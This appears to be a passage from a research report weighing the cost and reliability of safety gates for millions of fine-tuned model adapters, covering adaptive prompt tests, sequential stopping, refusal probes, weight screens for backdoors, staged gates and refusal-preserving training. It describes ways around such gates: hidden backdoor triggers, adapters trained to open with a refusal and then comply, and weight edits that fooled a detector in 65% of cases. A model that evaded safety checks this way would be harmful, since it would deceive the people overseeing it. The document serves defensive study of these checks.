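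Cheap training also makes it easier to keep trying to pass the gate. Someone could submit 100 versions of a personal adapter on Tinker for $13, and testing them with GPT-5 as the judge would cost $90 (own arithmetic). If the service didn't charge for versions that failed, the attempts could cost even less. A flat fee per job would discourage this. Together AI's $4.00 minimum would cover a 90-cent test several times over, although the company doesn't describe it as a safety-testing fee. But $4 is about 30 times what the tokens for a personal adapter cost, and a user who retrained the adapter every month would pay $48 a year.

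Expected harm is a better guide in principle. A test is worth running if

q × c × H > C + (1 − q) × f × B

Here q is the chance that the variant is unsafe, c is the share of unsafe variants that the gate catches, and H is the average harm an unsafe variant would do if the gate let it through. C is the cost of the test, f is the false-alarm rate, and B is the cost of each false alarm.

Suppose the gate catches half of the unsafe variants and blocks 1% of the good ones, and each false alarm takes a reviewer 15 minutes at $20 an hour. B is then $5. The table gives the average harm per unsafe variant at which the test starts to pay for itself.

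| Chance that a variant is unsafe | 90-cent test | 11-cent test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $38 | $6 |
| 0.1% | $1,900 | $320 |

These figures are the report's own calculations from guessed inputs, but they still help show what the decision depends on. With the cheap judge, false alarms cost the service about 5 cents per variant, nearly half as much as the test, so a cheaper judge that raises more false alarms can end up saving nothing.

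H is hard to estimate. Most owners probably never send a request that the base model would have refused, so for them H is close to zero even if the adapter has lost its refusals. The few who do could cause enormous harm, but anyone the gate stops can still fine-tune an open model at home. The gate therefore prevents only the extra harm that the service's own model makes possible. That harm may be small for a variant of an 8-billion-weight open model and large for a variant of a leading closed one. This is a reason to spend more on testing variants of stronger models, even when their adapters cost no more to make.

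A service has to cover these costs from its revenue, which sets a practical limit on them. Someone who asks their personal adapter ten questions a day takes 33 days to ask as many as a 330-prompt gate. At Tinker's prices, a year of that use brings in about 73 cents, less than the cost of one test with GPT-5 as the judge. If the service retrained and tested the adapter every month, the tests would cost $10.80 a year, or $1.34 with Llama Guard 4 (own arithmetic). Longer conversations would bring in more, but Huynh considers Tinker's output price too high for everyday traffic, which suggests that a service built for such traffic would earn even less per question.

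If the owner paid a subscription of $10 a month, even the expensive judge would cost about 9% of the revenue, and the cheap one about 1% (own arithmetic).

The gate can also look cheap beside the cost of hosting. Fireworks AI requires a dedicated deployment for adapters and charges for the processor's time as well as for the tokens. If 100 adapters share an H100, each costs 7 cents an hour, so a 90-cent test costs as much as 13 hours of hosting (own arithmetic). When the company launched its fine-tuning service, it offered to keep 100 models ready for use at no extra cost.

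A million adapters at 100 per processor would need 10,000 processors, which would cost $70,000 an hour (own arithmetic). No service could afford that if each user asked only a few questions a day, so a service with millions of personal adapters would have to load them only when their owners are active, as Sheng and colleagues' system can. With hosting that efficient, the cost of the gate is again noticeable by comparison.

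### How long the owner waits

The prompts on a fixed list don't depend on one another, so a service can send them all at once. With enough processors, the test takes as long as generating and judging the slowest answer. A 300-token answer takes six seconds at 50 tokens per second, so the test could finish in perhaps ten seconds. On one processor that generates 5,000 tokens per second across a full batch, the 330 answers would take about 20 seconds (own arithmetic, with assumed speeds).

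Capacity is a bigger problem than waiting time for a service that retrains everyone's adapter overnight. At the same speed, a million variants would need 5,500 processor-hours to generate their answers, or about 690 processors for eight hours. At $7.00 an hour, that comes to $38,500, less than the $66,000 that Tinker would charge for the same answers (own arithmetic). Judging can also cost less, since Morph reports that Together AI offers discounts of up to 50% on requests that can wait.

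An auditing agent can't split up its work this way, because what it does in one turn often depends on what it found in the last. With more processors, a service could run more of Egler and colleagues' several-minute audits at once, but each audit would still take nearly as long.

The ten-audit version takes longer still because, although the ten audits can run side by side, the final auditor can't start until the slowest one finishes. If a simple audit takes five minutes, the owner would probably wait at least ten. Giving each of a million variants one simple audit within a day would mean running about 3,500 audits at once (own arithmetic).

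How much an audit's delay matters depends on how the adapter was made. Training took 47 minutes in one of the OpenAI jobs described earlier, so a five-minute audit would have added about a tenth. Fireworks AI advertised that it could turn a dataset into a working model in minutes, so an audit might double the wait. The delay would hardly matter for an adapter that a phone trains overnight, because nobody is waiting for it.

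A hypernetwork generates an adapter within seconds, perhaps just after the user has filled in a profile, so a five-minute audit would make the wait a hundred times longer. The service could let the user talk to the base model until the audit finishes. Most people who kept the adapter for months would hardly notice the delay.

That doesn't help with adapters made for a single task. With a method like Text-to-LoRA, a service could generate an adapter from one sentence, use it for five questions and throw it away. The user might leave before an audit finished. Even in a ten-second test, the adapter would have to answer 66 times as many questions as it would for its user.

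## Cheaper tests for a single adapter and what each gives up

A 330-prompt test is excessive for an adapter that costs a fifth of a cent to make and may answer only five questions. A service can spend less by sending fewer prompts, stopping as soon as the result is clear, reading only the start of each answer, or not asking for answers. The table shows what each option would cost at the previous section's prices and prompt lengths.

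| Test of one variant (own arithmetic) | With GPT-5 as judge | With Llama Guard 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 330 prompts, full answers | 90 cents | 11 cents |
| Early stopping, 40 prompts on average | 11 cents | 1.4 cents |
| 10 selected prompts | 2.7 cents | 0.3 cents |
| 330 prompts, first-token probabilities or activations only | 0.6 cents, no judge | 0.6 cents, no judge |
| Adapter weights only | almost nothing | almost nothing |

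### Choosing the most informative prompts

Many prompts in a safety benchmark reveal little about any particular model, because nearly every model refuses them or nearly every model answers them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, measures how much each one reveals. It treats prompts as exam questions and safe answers as correct ones:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's safety "ability" and b is the prompt's difficulty, the ability at which a model answers it safely half the time. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The prompt's information about a model is a²P(1 − P). If a is 2, the information is 1 when the model answers the prompt safely half the time and 0.08 when it does so 98% of the time (own arithmetic).

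An adaptive test starts with a guess at θ, sends the most informative prompt, updates the guess after the answer and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used this method to test general ability. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) tested general ability with a small fixed set of about 1–3% of the original questions.

The savings are just as large for safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to the answers of 192 chat models on eight benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the ranking of ten held-out models with at least 80% fewer prompts wherever a correlation above 0.90 was attainable. In the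 best case, this took about six of 5,694 prompts.

But deciding whether to block one variant is harder than ranking ten models. By the formula for clean results, ten safe answers rule out only violation rates above 26%. Drawing a stronger conclusion from the adaptive test requires assuming that the variant behaves like the models used to calibrate the test, so that if it refuses the difficult prompts, it will also refuse the easy ones.

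Fine-tuning can break that assumption. A variant trained on sales scripts might start helping with fraud but still refuse everything else. Its answers to ten prompts about other subjects would look fine, and the formula would predict the rest from models without this damage. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have a partial remedy, a statistic that flags models that fail easy prompts but pass hard ones. It caught at least 80% of the models they had told to behave more cautiously on only some prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But that test used 196 prompts, and ten would leave little pattern to check.

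When selecting prompts, both studies dropped those on which the calibration models didn't differ, since these don't show which ordinary model is safer. But if all 77 models refuse a request, a variant that answers it has almost certainly been damaged, so a gate should keep some of these prompts.

Even among ordinary models, a prompt that separates one group well may not separate another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts. On the other half, these prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. A statistical correction raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The drop could well be larger between released chat models and variants that have lost their refusals.

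One short test may not be enough, because the same researchers found that the eight benchmarks measure three abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They built a fixed 25-prompt test for each ability. Running all three would cost about 21 cents per variant with GPT-5 as the judge or 2.5 cents with Llama Guard 4 (own arithmetic).

A service has an advantage over a general tester because it already knows the base model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a 40-prompt test to estimate the ability of a model behind a commercial API and compare it with an earlier estimate, to see whether the model has changed. A gate that limits how much ability may change could compare a fine-tuned model with its base in the same way. Before trusting the result, the service would have to calibrate the prompts on its own variants, including some it had damaged on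 purpose.

### Stopping when the result is clear

A 330-prompt test can stop early if a variant gives harmful answers to five of the first six prompts. The standard rule for stopping early is Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. After each answer, it compares how likely the results so far would be under an acceptable violation rate and under an unacceptable one.

Suppose a 1% rate of harmful answers is acceptable, a 10% rate is not, and the service will accept a 5% chance of blocking an acceptable variant and a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable one. The score starts at zero. Each harmful answer adds ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30, because it is ten times as likely at the 10% rate as at the 1% rate. Each safe answer is slightly less likely at the 10% rate and adds ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095. The gate blocks the variant when the score reaches +2.94 and passes it at −2.94. *Bits Leaked per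 Query* (2025) gives these limits as ±ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the accepted chance of each error, along with Wald's result that neither chance will exceed ε.

In practice, the gate only has to count harmful answers:

| Harmful answers so far | Passes at prompt | Blocks if the latest harmful answer came by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | never |
| 1 | 57 | never |
| 2 | 82 | 19 |
| 3 | 107 | 44 |

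The gate needs about 40 prompts on average for a variant with a true rate of 1%, and about 24 for one with a rate of 10%. Wald's approximate formula gives 37 and 18, which are too low because the formula ignores how far the last answer pushes the score past the limit. The gate wrongly blocks the good variant about 2.3% of the time and passes the bad one 5% of the time. A fixed-length test with nearly the same error rates needs 61 prompts and blocks at three harmful answers (own arithmetic).

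Early stopping saves about a third of the prompts on good variants and 60% on bad ones. The rest of the reduction from 330 prompts comes from using the test to make a coarser distinction. It can tell 1% from 10%, but a variant at 4% passes about 55% of the time.

The test can also miss a variant that fails in only one category. If a variant complies with every request in one of 13 equally common categories and refuses everything else, its overall compliance rate is 7.7%, and it passes about one time in eight. If it complies with only half the requests in that category, it passes 58% of the time (own arithmetic). Running the test separately in each category would fix this, but it would take about 500 prompts for a good variant, more than the full test it would replace.

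Sending prompts one at a time would also be slow. The gate can instead send the first 31 together, and 73% of variants with a 1% rate will pass on that batch alone (own arithmetic).

The savings from early stopping and adaptive selection may not multiply when the two are combined. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which develops stopping rules for testing language models, warns that adaptive selection can make the stopping decision unreliable. The calculation above assumes that every prompt has the same chance of drawing a harmful answer, but an adaptive test selects prompts because that chance differs between them.

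### Reading only the first tokens

Many models refuse with the same few words. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, measured first-token probabilities in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers. The model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless requests was "Here", at 0.26.

A service that runs the model can read these probabilities after processing the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it doesn't need to generate an answer or run a judge. A full answer shows only whether the variant refused this time, whereas the probabilities can reveal from a single prompt that the chance of refusal has fallen from 99% to 70%. Such a fall would help users who repeat a request until it works.

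Severe damage is easy to detect from the probabilities a model assigns to refusal openings. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) added up these probabilities for 22 openings in five models. The totals ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 after it. If these ranges held for other models, a threshold of 0.3 would separate all damaged variants from untouched ones.

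The probability of "I" as the first token can be a misleading measure of refusal, because "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help". *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports an average log-probability for "I" of −1.37, or about 25%, on 658 rewritten prompts that drew no detectable refusal. For the complete sentence "I can't fulfill that request.", the average was −8.37, or about 0.02% (percentages calculated for this report). A gate based only on the first token would have indicated a fair chance of refusal in a model that wasn't refusing.

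Scoring a whole refusal sentence helps, but only if it is the sentence the variant would use. A personal adapter trained on someone's texts may refuse with "lol no", and the gate would record a lost refusal although only the wording had changed. The same error can occur with a variant that answers everything in a fixed data format. Most of the disagreements Lee and colleagues found between their refusal and harm scores were of this kind.

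Errors in the other direction are worse, because they let unsafe variants through. One of the attacks that Egler and colleagues copied trains a model to talk about policy first and then comply. The start of its response can look like a refusal, with the harmful content a few sentences later. An attacker who knew that the gate checked only the start of each response could train a model to do this.

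The method also needs a base model that already refuses harmful requests. Lee and colleagues left Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 out of their experiments because the unmodified model refused only 16–18% of the requests in AdvBench. With so few refusals in the base model, even a badly damaged variant would hardly differ from it.

### Reading activations before the answer

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its words. If h is the list of activations at one position in the text, a linear probe computes

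P(refusal) = σ(w·h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In theory, this could recognize an intention to refuse whatever words the variant was going to use.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe on just 256 examples, and it was more than 95% accurate on held-out ones. The refusals were answers to harmful requests from AdvBench and the other answers were from ordinary chats, so the probe might partly have learned to recognize harmful subjects rather than refusals.

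Their main result suggests that the probe learned more than the subject of a request. They applied it to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the thinking and stayed about as high as in well-aligned models, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The request hadn't changed, so its subject alone can't explain the fall.

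A probe in the wrong place can therefore let an unsafe model through the gate. A probe that read the activations halfway through the thinking would detect a strong intention to refuse in a model that was about to comply. *First Token Matters* (2026), which also compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones, finds the drop at a different position, the first token the model generates. A service would have to find the right position for each base model.

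Reading just before the answer is also expensive in a reasoning model, because the model has to generate its thinking first. At 2,000 tokens per answer, most of them thinking, the probe would save the cost of the judge but little of the 40 cents spent generating 330 answers. The gate could cut the thinking short, but models refused more often when Yin and colleagues did this, so the gate would make the model seem safer than it is for users.

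The other question is whether a probe trained on the base model still works after fine-tuning. If each variant needed its own probe, the service would first have to collect and label that variant's answers, which is the work the probe was meant to avoid.

The available evidence is encouraging but concerns something slightly different. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained probes on raw models, before any safety training, and used them on the instruction-tuned versions to read out facts that these versions refuse to give. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that such probes often transfer. It also found that probes for harmful requests transfer to models trained on another model's reasoning.

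Neither study tested whether a refusal probe still works after fine-tuning. A variant can stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them internally as harmful, as the reasoning models did. A probe for harmful requests would then transfer perfectly but miss the loss of refusal. The second study also notes that fine-tuning preserves most of a model's internal representations but can change the parts that safety training targets, which a refusal probe relies on.

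A service could check whether a refusal probe is reliable for its own base model. It would train the probe once, run it on a few hundred variants, including some deliberately damaged ones, and compare the scores with the results of a full test. Until someone has done that, a refusal probe is a plausible first screen, but it doesn't justify skipping the test of the model's answers.

### Screening the weights

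The cheapest test checks the adapter's matrices A and B for signs of harmful training without running the model. Reading a million 8 MB adapters at 1 GB per second would take about 2.2 hours and cost $16 in processor time at $7.00 an hour (own arithmetic). Generating the adapters would cost much more, even with a hypernetwork.

Most of this research looks for backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Prompt tests are weakest here because the tester doesn't know the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. These are five statistics of the correction BA for each of four matrices in a single layer, including its overall size and how much of it lies in one dominant direction. A simple classifier trained on these numbers sorted 50 clean and 50 backdoored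 adapters without a mistake on each of three base models.

The test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, so this shows only that the method can recognize attacks it was trained on. The method raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8% (own arithmetic), which would send 58,000 of a million harmless adapters for further testing.

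Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested unfamiliar attacks in *PEFTGuard*. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters and trained a neural network to read the corrections from every layer. The table shows the network's accuracy with four kinds of trigger, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Classifier trained on (Sun and colleagues) | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
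|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 54% | 54% | 64% |
| Rare word | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sentence structure | 61% | 57% | 99% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The classifier was nearly perfect on familiar triggers but close to guessing in 11 of the 12 unfamiliar pairings. Part of the problem was a misplaced threshold, because the classifier often did score backdoored adapters higher than clean ones. A service can't correct the threshold without examples of the new attack. When Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of trigger and combined several classifiers, accuracy on the fourth rose to 90–95%. Varied training examples evidently matter a great deal, but all four attacks came from the same news-sorting task.

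A change of training method can reverse the classifier's ratings. The classifier worked well on three variants of LoRA, but on a fourth, AdaLoRA, it rated every backdoored adapter as safer than every clean one.

Sun and colleagues also let an attacker train a copy of the classifier and adjust an adapter's weights to fool it. With one medium-strength adjustment, 65% of the adapters got past the classifier, accuracy on the normal task didn't change, and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time on average. Given these results, their conclusion that evasion isn't worthwhile for the attacker because the backdoor stops working properly seems optimistic.

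For a gate, lost refusals matter more than backdoors, but the evidence on detecting them is thinner. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for one small Llama model. Some learned from inverted human preferences, so training rewarded the more harmful of two answers. These adapters gave harmful answers to 26.6% of the 330 prompts from the Qi study, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Paul's classifier used the adapters' weights to separate the two groups perfectly, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the rate of harmful answers.

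The perfect separation proves less than it seems to. All the healthy adapters learned by imitating examples, and the harmful ones learned from pairs of answers, so the classifier could have recognized the training method instead of the harm. It also flagged adapters trained to be unhelpful, whose rate of harmful answers was only 15.3%. On adapters made by a third method, without ordinary training, the ranking came out exactly backwards. (That method left the model unable to write coherent text, so the failure may say little about usable adapters.)

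A service that trains every adapter itself, with one method and one set of settings, could avoid much of this problem. A service that accepts uploads would still face it, as would one that switched to a hypernetwork but kept its old screen, because the new weights would come from a different process.

Many of these statistics also stay the same when an adapter's change to the weights is reversed. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning on LoRAs* that flipping the sign of one of an adapter's two matrices leaves the strengths of its directions unchanged but can completely change what the adapter does. In the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, an adapter that weakens refusals would have the same 20 numbers as its sign-reversed copy, which pushes the model the opposite way.

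Screening weights isn't fully private either. Putterman and colleagues trained models to predict from an adapter's weights which data it was trained on and, for image-model adapters, whether the person depicted had facial hair.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that doesn't depend on known attacks. It finds the strongest directions in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, then watches for inputs that activate those directions unusually. Across nine setups, it flagged 93–100% of the answers to triggered prompts, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs. But it works while the model is in use, so it can't clear an adapter beforehand, and it has to learn what is normal for each one. By the paper's bound, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% in a 32-layer model would take about 256,000 ordinary inputs (own arithmetic), although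 the method did better than the bound in practice.

In some cases, reading the weights is the only acceptable test. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) screens image adapters for child sexual abuse material without generating any images. Its detectors can learn from harmless substitutes for the illegal material, but each base model needs its own detector.

### A staged gate

None of these tests is good enough to decide alone, but a service can use one to choose which adapters get a deeper test. In such a *staged gate*, a cheap screen checks every adapter, passes those that look fine and sends the doubtful ones on. If the screen costs C₁, the deeper test costs C₂ and the screen flags a share s of all adapters, the average cost is

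C = C₁ + s × C₂

The gate catches an unsafe adapter only if both stages catch it. If the screen catches a share c₁ of the unsafe adapters and the deeper test catches a share c₂ of those it receives, the gate catches c₁ × c₂ of all unsafe adapters.

The table compares two settings of the screen on a hypothetical million adapters, 5% of them unsafe. The screen costs 0.64 cents per adapter, the same as a first-token test. The deeper test costs $10 per adapter, catches 95% of the unsafe adapters it tests and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. All the error rates are invented.

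| Gate (own arithmetic, invented rates) | Deeper tests | Total cost | Unsafe adapters caught | Missed | Safe adapters blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper test for every adapter | 1,000,000 | $10.0 million | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 |
| Screen catches 80%, flags 10% of safe adapters | 135,000 | $1.36 million | 38,000 | 12,000 | 950 |
| Screen catches 95%, flags 40% of safe adapters | 427,500 | $4.28 million | 45,125 | 4,875 | 3,800 |

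With the first setting, the staged gate costs 86% less than testing everything deeply and blocks a tenth as many safe adapters, but it misses nearly five times as many unsafe ones. Of the 12,000 misses, 10,000 happen in the screen, so those adapters never get the deeper test. Even a perfect deeper test would catch only 40,000 unsafe adapters instead of 38,000, because only 80% of them get past the screen to be tested.

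Beyond that point, any additional spending has to go into the first stage. Switching to the more sensitive setting catches another 7,125 unsafe adapters for $2.9 million, or about $410 each. Running the deep test on every adapter would catch 2,375 more at about $2,400 each (own arithmetic). Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm an average unsafe adapter would do.

Two different screens might be more cost-effective than one with a very low threshold for flagging. Suppose each screen catches 80% of unsafe adapters and flags 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Sending an adapter to the deeper test when either screen flags it would then send 96% of unsafe adapters there, and the whole gate would catch 45,600 unsafe adapters for about $2.3 million. If both screens miss the same unsafe adapters, the second adds no protection.

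Paul suggests that reading weights and reading activations are unlikely to fail on the same adapters, since the directions the two methods use have almost nothing in common. But both methods classified all of Paul's adapters correctly, so there were no mistakes to compare, and both could still misclassify the same adapter.

The two stages should also check for different problems. If the screen covers the openings of answers to 330 plain requests and the deeper test covers full answers to the same requests, both will miss a variant that misbehaves only on prompts resembling its training data. An auditing agent or a test with tailored prompts would add more as the second stage, but it would run only on variants the screen had flagged.

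An attacker only has to get past the first stage, so a staged gate is as easy to fool as its initial screening test. Using the screen only to block adapters, and testing all the others deeply, would fix this. But it would save almost nothing, because the 95% of adapters in the example that are safe would all need the deeper test.

If users start making adapters in a way that the screen doesn't detect, it will flag fewer of them and the service will spend less on deeper tests, so the failure can look like an improvement. To catch this, the service could also run the deeper test on a random 1% of the adapters that pass the screen. With the first setting in the table, that would cost about $87,000 and find about 95 unsafe adapters, along with 86 false alarms that someone would have to check by hand (own arithmetic).

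## Whether every variant must be tested before it serves

The case that a service can't properly test millions of variants rests on four premises:

1. Customization can remove a model's refusals without anyone intending it.
2. Only a test of the finished variant shows whether it has.
3. An informative test has a minimum cost.
4. A service with millions of variants can't pay that cost for each of them.

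If all four are true, either the gate's verdicts tell the service little or some variants answer users untested.

Whether the service can afford to test every adapter depends on which tests count as informative. A $10 monthly subscription would easily cover 330 plain prompts per adapter, but those miss triggers and codes. The service cannot afford the audits that might find them, because ten audits of an adapter retrained every month would use up the whole subscription. For throwaway adapters made by a hypernetwork, even the plain prompts cost too much.

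### Training that preserves refusals

If a training method reliably kept refusals intact, the service wouldn't have to look for damage afterwards. *RefusalGuard* proposes one such method. The researchers first find the directions in the base model's activations that are associated with refusing. They then freeze the model and train small edits to its activations, with a penalty for edits along those directions:

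loss = task loss + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h and h′ are the lists of activations before and after the edit. P keeps only the part of the change along the refusal directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Edits in other directions carry no penalty, so the model can still learn the task.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on three harmless datasets covering school mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. After ordinary LoRA training, the model gave harmful answers to 33–40% of harmful prompts. With the new method, it gave harmful answers to 3.5–5.5%, and its accuracy on the task was about two percentage points lower than with LoRA. After training on ten harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 69–75% of harmful prompts with LoRA and 0.9–2% with the new method.

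The protected model did much worse on another measure in the same paper. After the mathematics training, it refused 95–97% of harmful prompts, yet 24–27% of its answers got the top or near-top rating for harmfulness. Either the model often refused and then helped anyway, or one of the two measures is unreliable. The method also trains edits to activations instead of the matrices A and B, so a service built around LoRA adapters would have to change how it serves models.

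Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, keep LoRA and change what the training rewards. Their loss has two parts, one for failing to imitate the customer's examples and one for departing from the base model's word probabilities:

loss = (1 − β) × imitation loss + β × departure from the base model, where β = 0.1 + 0.8s

The risk signal s runs from 0 to 1 and comes from either a probe on the base model's activations or a judge that reads the models' answers. When an example looks dangerous, β rises towards 0.9 and the training mostly holds the variant to the base model's behavior. The variant can learn freely from examples that look harmless.

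This works well against openly harmful data. After 20 passes over 300 harmful examples, five small models gave harmful answers to about 97% of test prompts with ordinary training and to 2–9% with the adaptive method. The results after harmless training on school mathematics are less impressive:

| Model (Goel and colleagues) | Harmful answers before training | After ordinary training | After adaptive training |
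|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% |

A gate with a 10% threshold would still block three of the five protected variants, probably because mathematics problems don't look dangerous, so the risk signal stays low and the training hardly restrains the variant. The same weakness probably explains the results for identity-shifting examples, which don't look dangerous either. On those, the adaptive method only reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 22.8% to 16.0%, compared with 3.4% before training.

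The paper is also unclear about which model served as the judge, naming GPT-4 in one place and gpt-oss-20b in another. One version of the method also uses gpt-oss-20b to supply the risk signal, and a variant trained with a judge's help may get better safety scores from that judge than from a different one.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies six methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The best method, DER, stores earlier examples and reuses them during the new training. It preserved safety on three models and three tasks, even when a large share of the customer's data was harmful.

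The studies use different prompts and judges, which makes it hard to tell which of these methods is best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues complain of the same problem in earlier work.

### Can a safe method replace a test?

A manufacturer can approve a production process and then inspect only a few of its products, because it controls the materials that go in. A fine-tuning service gets different training data from every customer, and it can't assume that a method approved on one base model will work on the next. In the table above, the same method and the same harmless data led to a rate of 1% for one model and 19% for another.

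Goel and colleagues show theoretically that, under simplified assumptions, a faulty risk signal can hurt training at most in proportion to the signal's average error. But the service doesn't know that error for a new customer's data, and it may be largest for the unusual data that most need protection. The result is far from a guarantee that a particular variant is safe.

Such a method can still reduce the number of unsafe variants, and it costs little. The version with the probe takes no longer than ordinary training, and the version with the judge takes 17.5% longer. The extra time would add about 2 cents to the 13-cent personal adapter in the earlier example, compared with 11 cents for the cheaper 330-prompt test (own arithmetic). Unlike the cost of a fixed test, this added cost is lower for smaller training jobs.

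Testing is less worthwhile when variants are less likely to be unsafe. Suppose safer training cuts the chance that a variant is unsafe from 5% to 0.5%. By the formula in the cost section, the 11-cent test then pays for itself only if an unsafe variant does at least $64 of harm on average, up from $6 (own arithmetic). The service could reasonably stop testing its least risky variants if it had measured the 0.5% rate on similar ones.

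None of this helps with adapters that customers trained elsewhere and uploaded. It doesn't directly help with hypernetworks either, because they produce an adapter without a training run in which to apply the penalty. The developer would have to build the protection into the hypernetwork.

### Reused verdicts and random samples

A service could save money by testing one variant and applying the result to others like it. If two customers upload the same adapter file for the same base model, one test is enough. If the adapters are merely similar, whether one test is enough depends on how they are similar.

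Having training data similar to an approved dataset isn't enough to exempt a variant from testing. Goel and colleagues added harmful examples to the Alpaca dataset, making up 1% of the total. After ordinary training on this mixture, their five models gave harmful answers to 70–93% of the test prompts. A customer could therefore change one example in a hundred in an approved dataset and get a variant that behaves very differently.

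Training on identical data can produce different results, as Fraser and colleagues found in runs with different seeds. This matters mainly when a result is close to the threshold, so a service could probably reuse a clear verdict when it retrains a variant with the same data and settings, and retest if the verdict was close. It shouldn't assume that two variants behave alike because their weights have similar summary statistics, since an adapter that weakens refusals can have the same statistics as one that strengthens them.

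The other way to save money is to test a random sample. Suppose a service tests 3,000 of its million adapters and finds 150 unsafe. If the test makes no mistakes, the service can be 95% confident that between 4.2% and 5.8% of all its adapters are unsafe. Testing the sample costs about $330 with Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and would cost the same for a service with ten million adapters (own arithmetic).

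But the sample doesn't show which of the other 997,000 adapters are unsafe. Some 42,000 to 58,000 of them are, and the service can't tell them from the safe ones. Even if all 3,000 sampled adapters were safe, the million could still include about 1,000 unsafe ones (own arithmetic).

Sampling is good at finding faults in the process that produces adapters. If a switch to a new base model doubled the share of unsafe adapters from 5% to 10%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 unsafe adapters instead of 50. At the old rate, a sample would rarely contain more than 65, so the service would notice the change and could stop making new adapters until it had fixed the problem. Sampling is unlikely to catch an individual attacker, however, because a single malicious adapter among a million has a 0.3% chance of being in a sample of 3,000 (own arithmetic).

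Testing a sample of adapters can support a claim about a training method, such as "fewer than 1% of adapters made this way are unsafe". But it does not protect the person who gets one of the unsafe adapters unless the service acts on the results.

### Smaller budgets for smaller risks

The service doesn't have to test every variant equally thoroughly. It could do more testing on those that have many users, come from new or suspicious customers, were trained on data from unknown sources, or can use tools such as email and payment systems.

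Suppose 990,000 of a million variants have one user each and the other 10,000 have 1,000 users each. The service could send ten selected prompts to each single-user variant for about $3,300 in total, and run the $10 audit on the other 10,000 for $100,000. Together these would cost about 1% of the $10 million needed to audit every variant, and the audited variants would serve 91% of users (own arithmetic).

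This is sensible if harm grows with the number of users, as accidental harm often does. A shopping assistant that gives dangerous advice to one customer in 10,000 will do more harm with a million customers than with one.

However, a variant's only user can be the person it harms. Someone who writes often about self-harm may train an adapter on those messages and later ask it for advice. Because a variant can misbehave mainly on inputs that resemble its training data, the harm could occur in the conversations where this user is most vulnerable, and a test of ten general prompts would probably miss the problem.

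An adapter's only user may be an attacker, who can use an unsafe one to write fraudulent messages to thousands of people, none of whom counts as a user. If single-user adapters get the lightest test, attackers will ask for them. A better measure of reach would include everyone the adapter's output or tools can affect, but the service can only guess who that is when the adapter is new.

The other risk factors have weaknesses too. How sensitive the training data looks could be a misleading guide to risk. He and colleagues (2024), whose work Fraser and colleagues summarize, concluded that among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage, so a folder of recipes could be riskier than a diary. A customer's good record means little if blocked customers can open new accounts, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent for users it has blocked.

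A service can account for some of this by testing every adapter for the worst harms, including self-harm. One or two factors, such as tool use, would trigger a deeper test regardless of how many users the adapter has. Any further spending could scale with the number of users. Most single-user adapters would still get only a test that a careful attacker can pass.

### Classifiers on live traffic

A serving-time classifier checks real conversations, so nobody has to guess a trigger phrase in advance. If someone uses the trigger and the variant gives a harmful answer in plain language, the classifier can block that answer even if the provider doesn't know whether the variant has lost its refusals.

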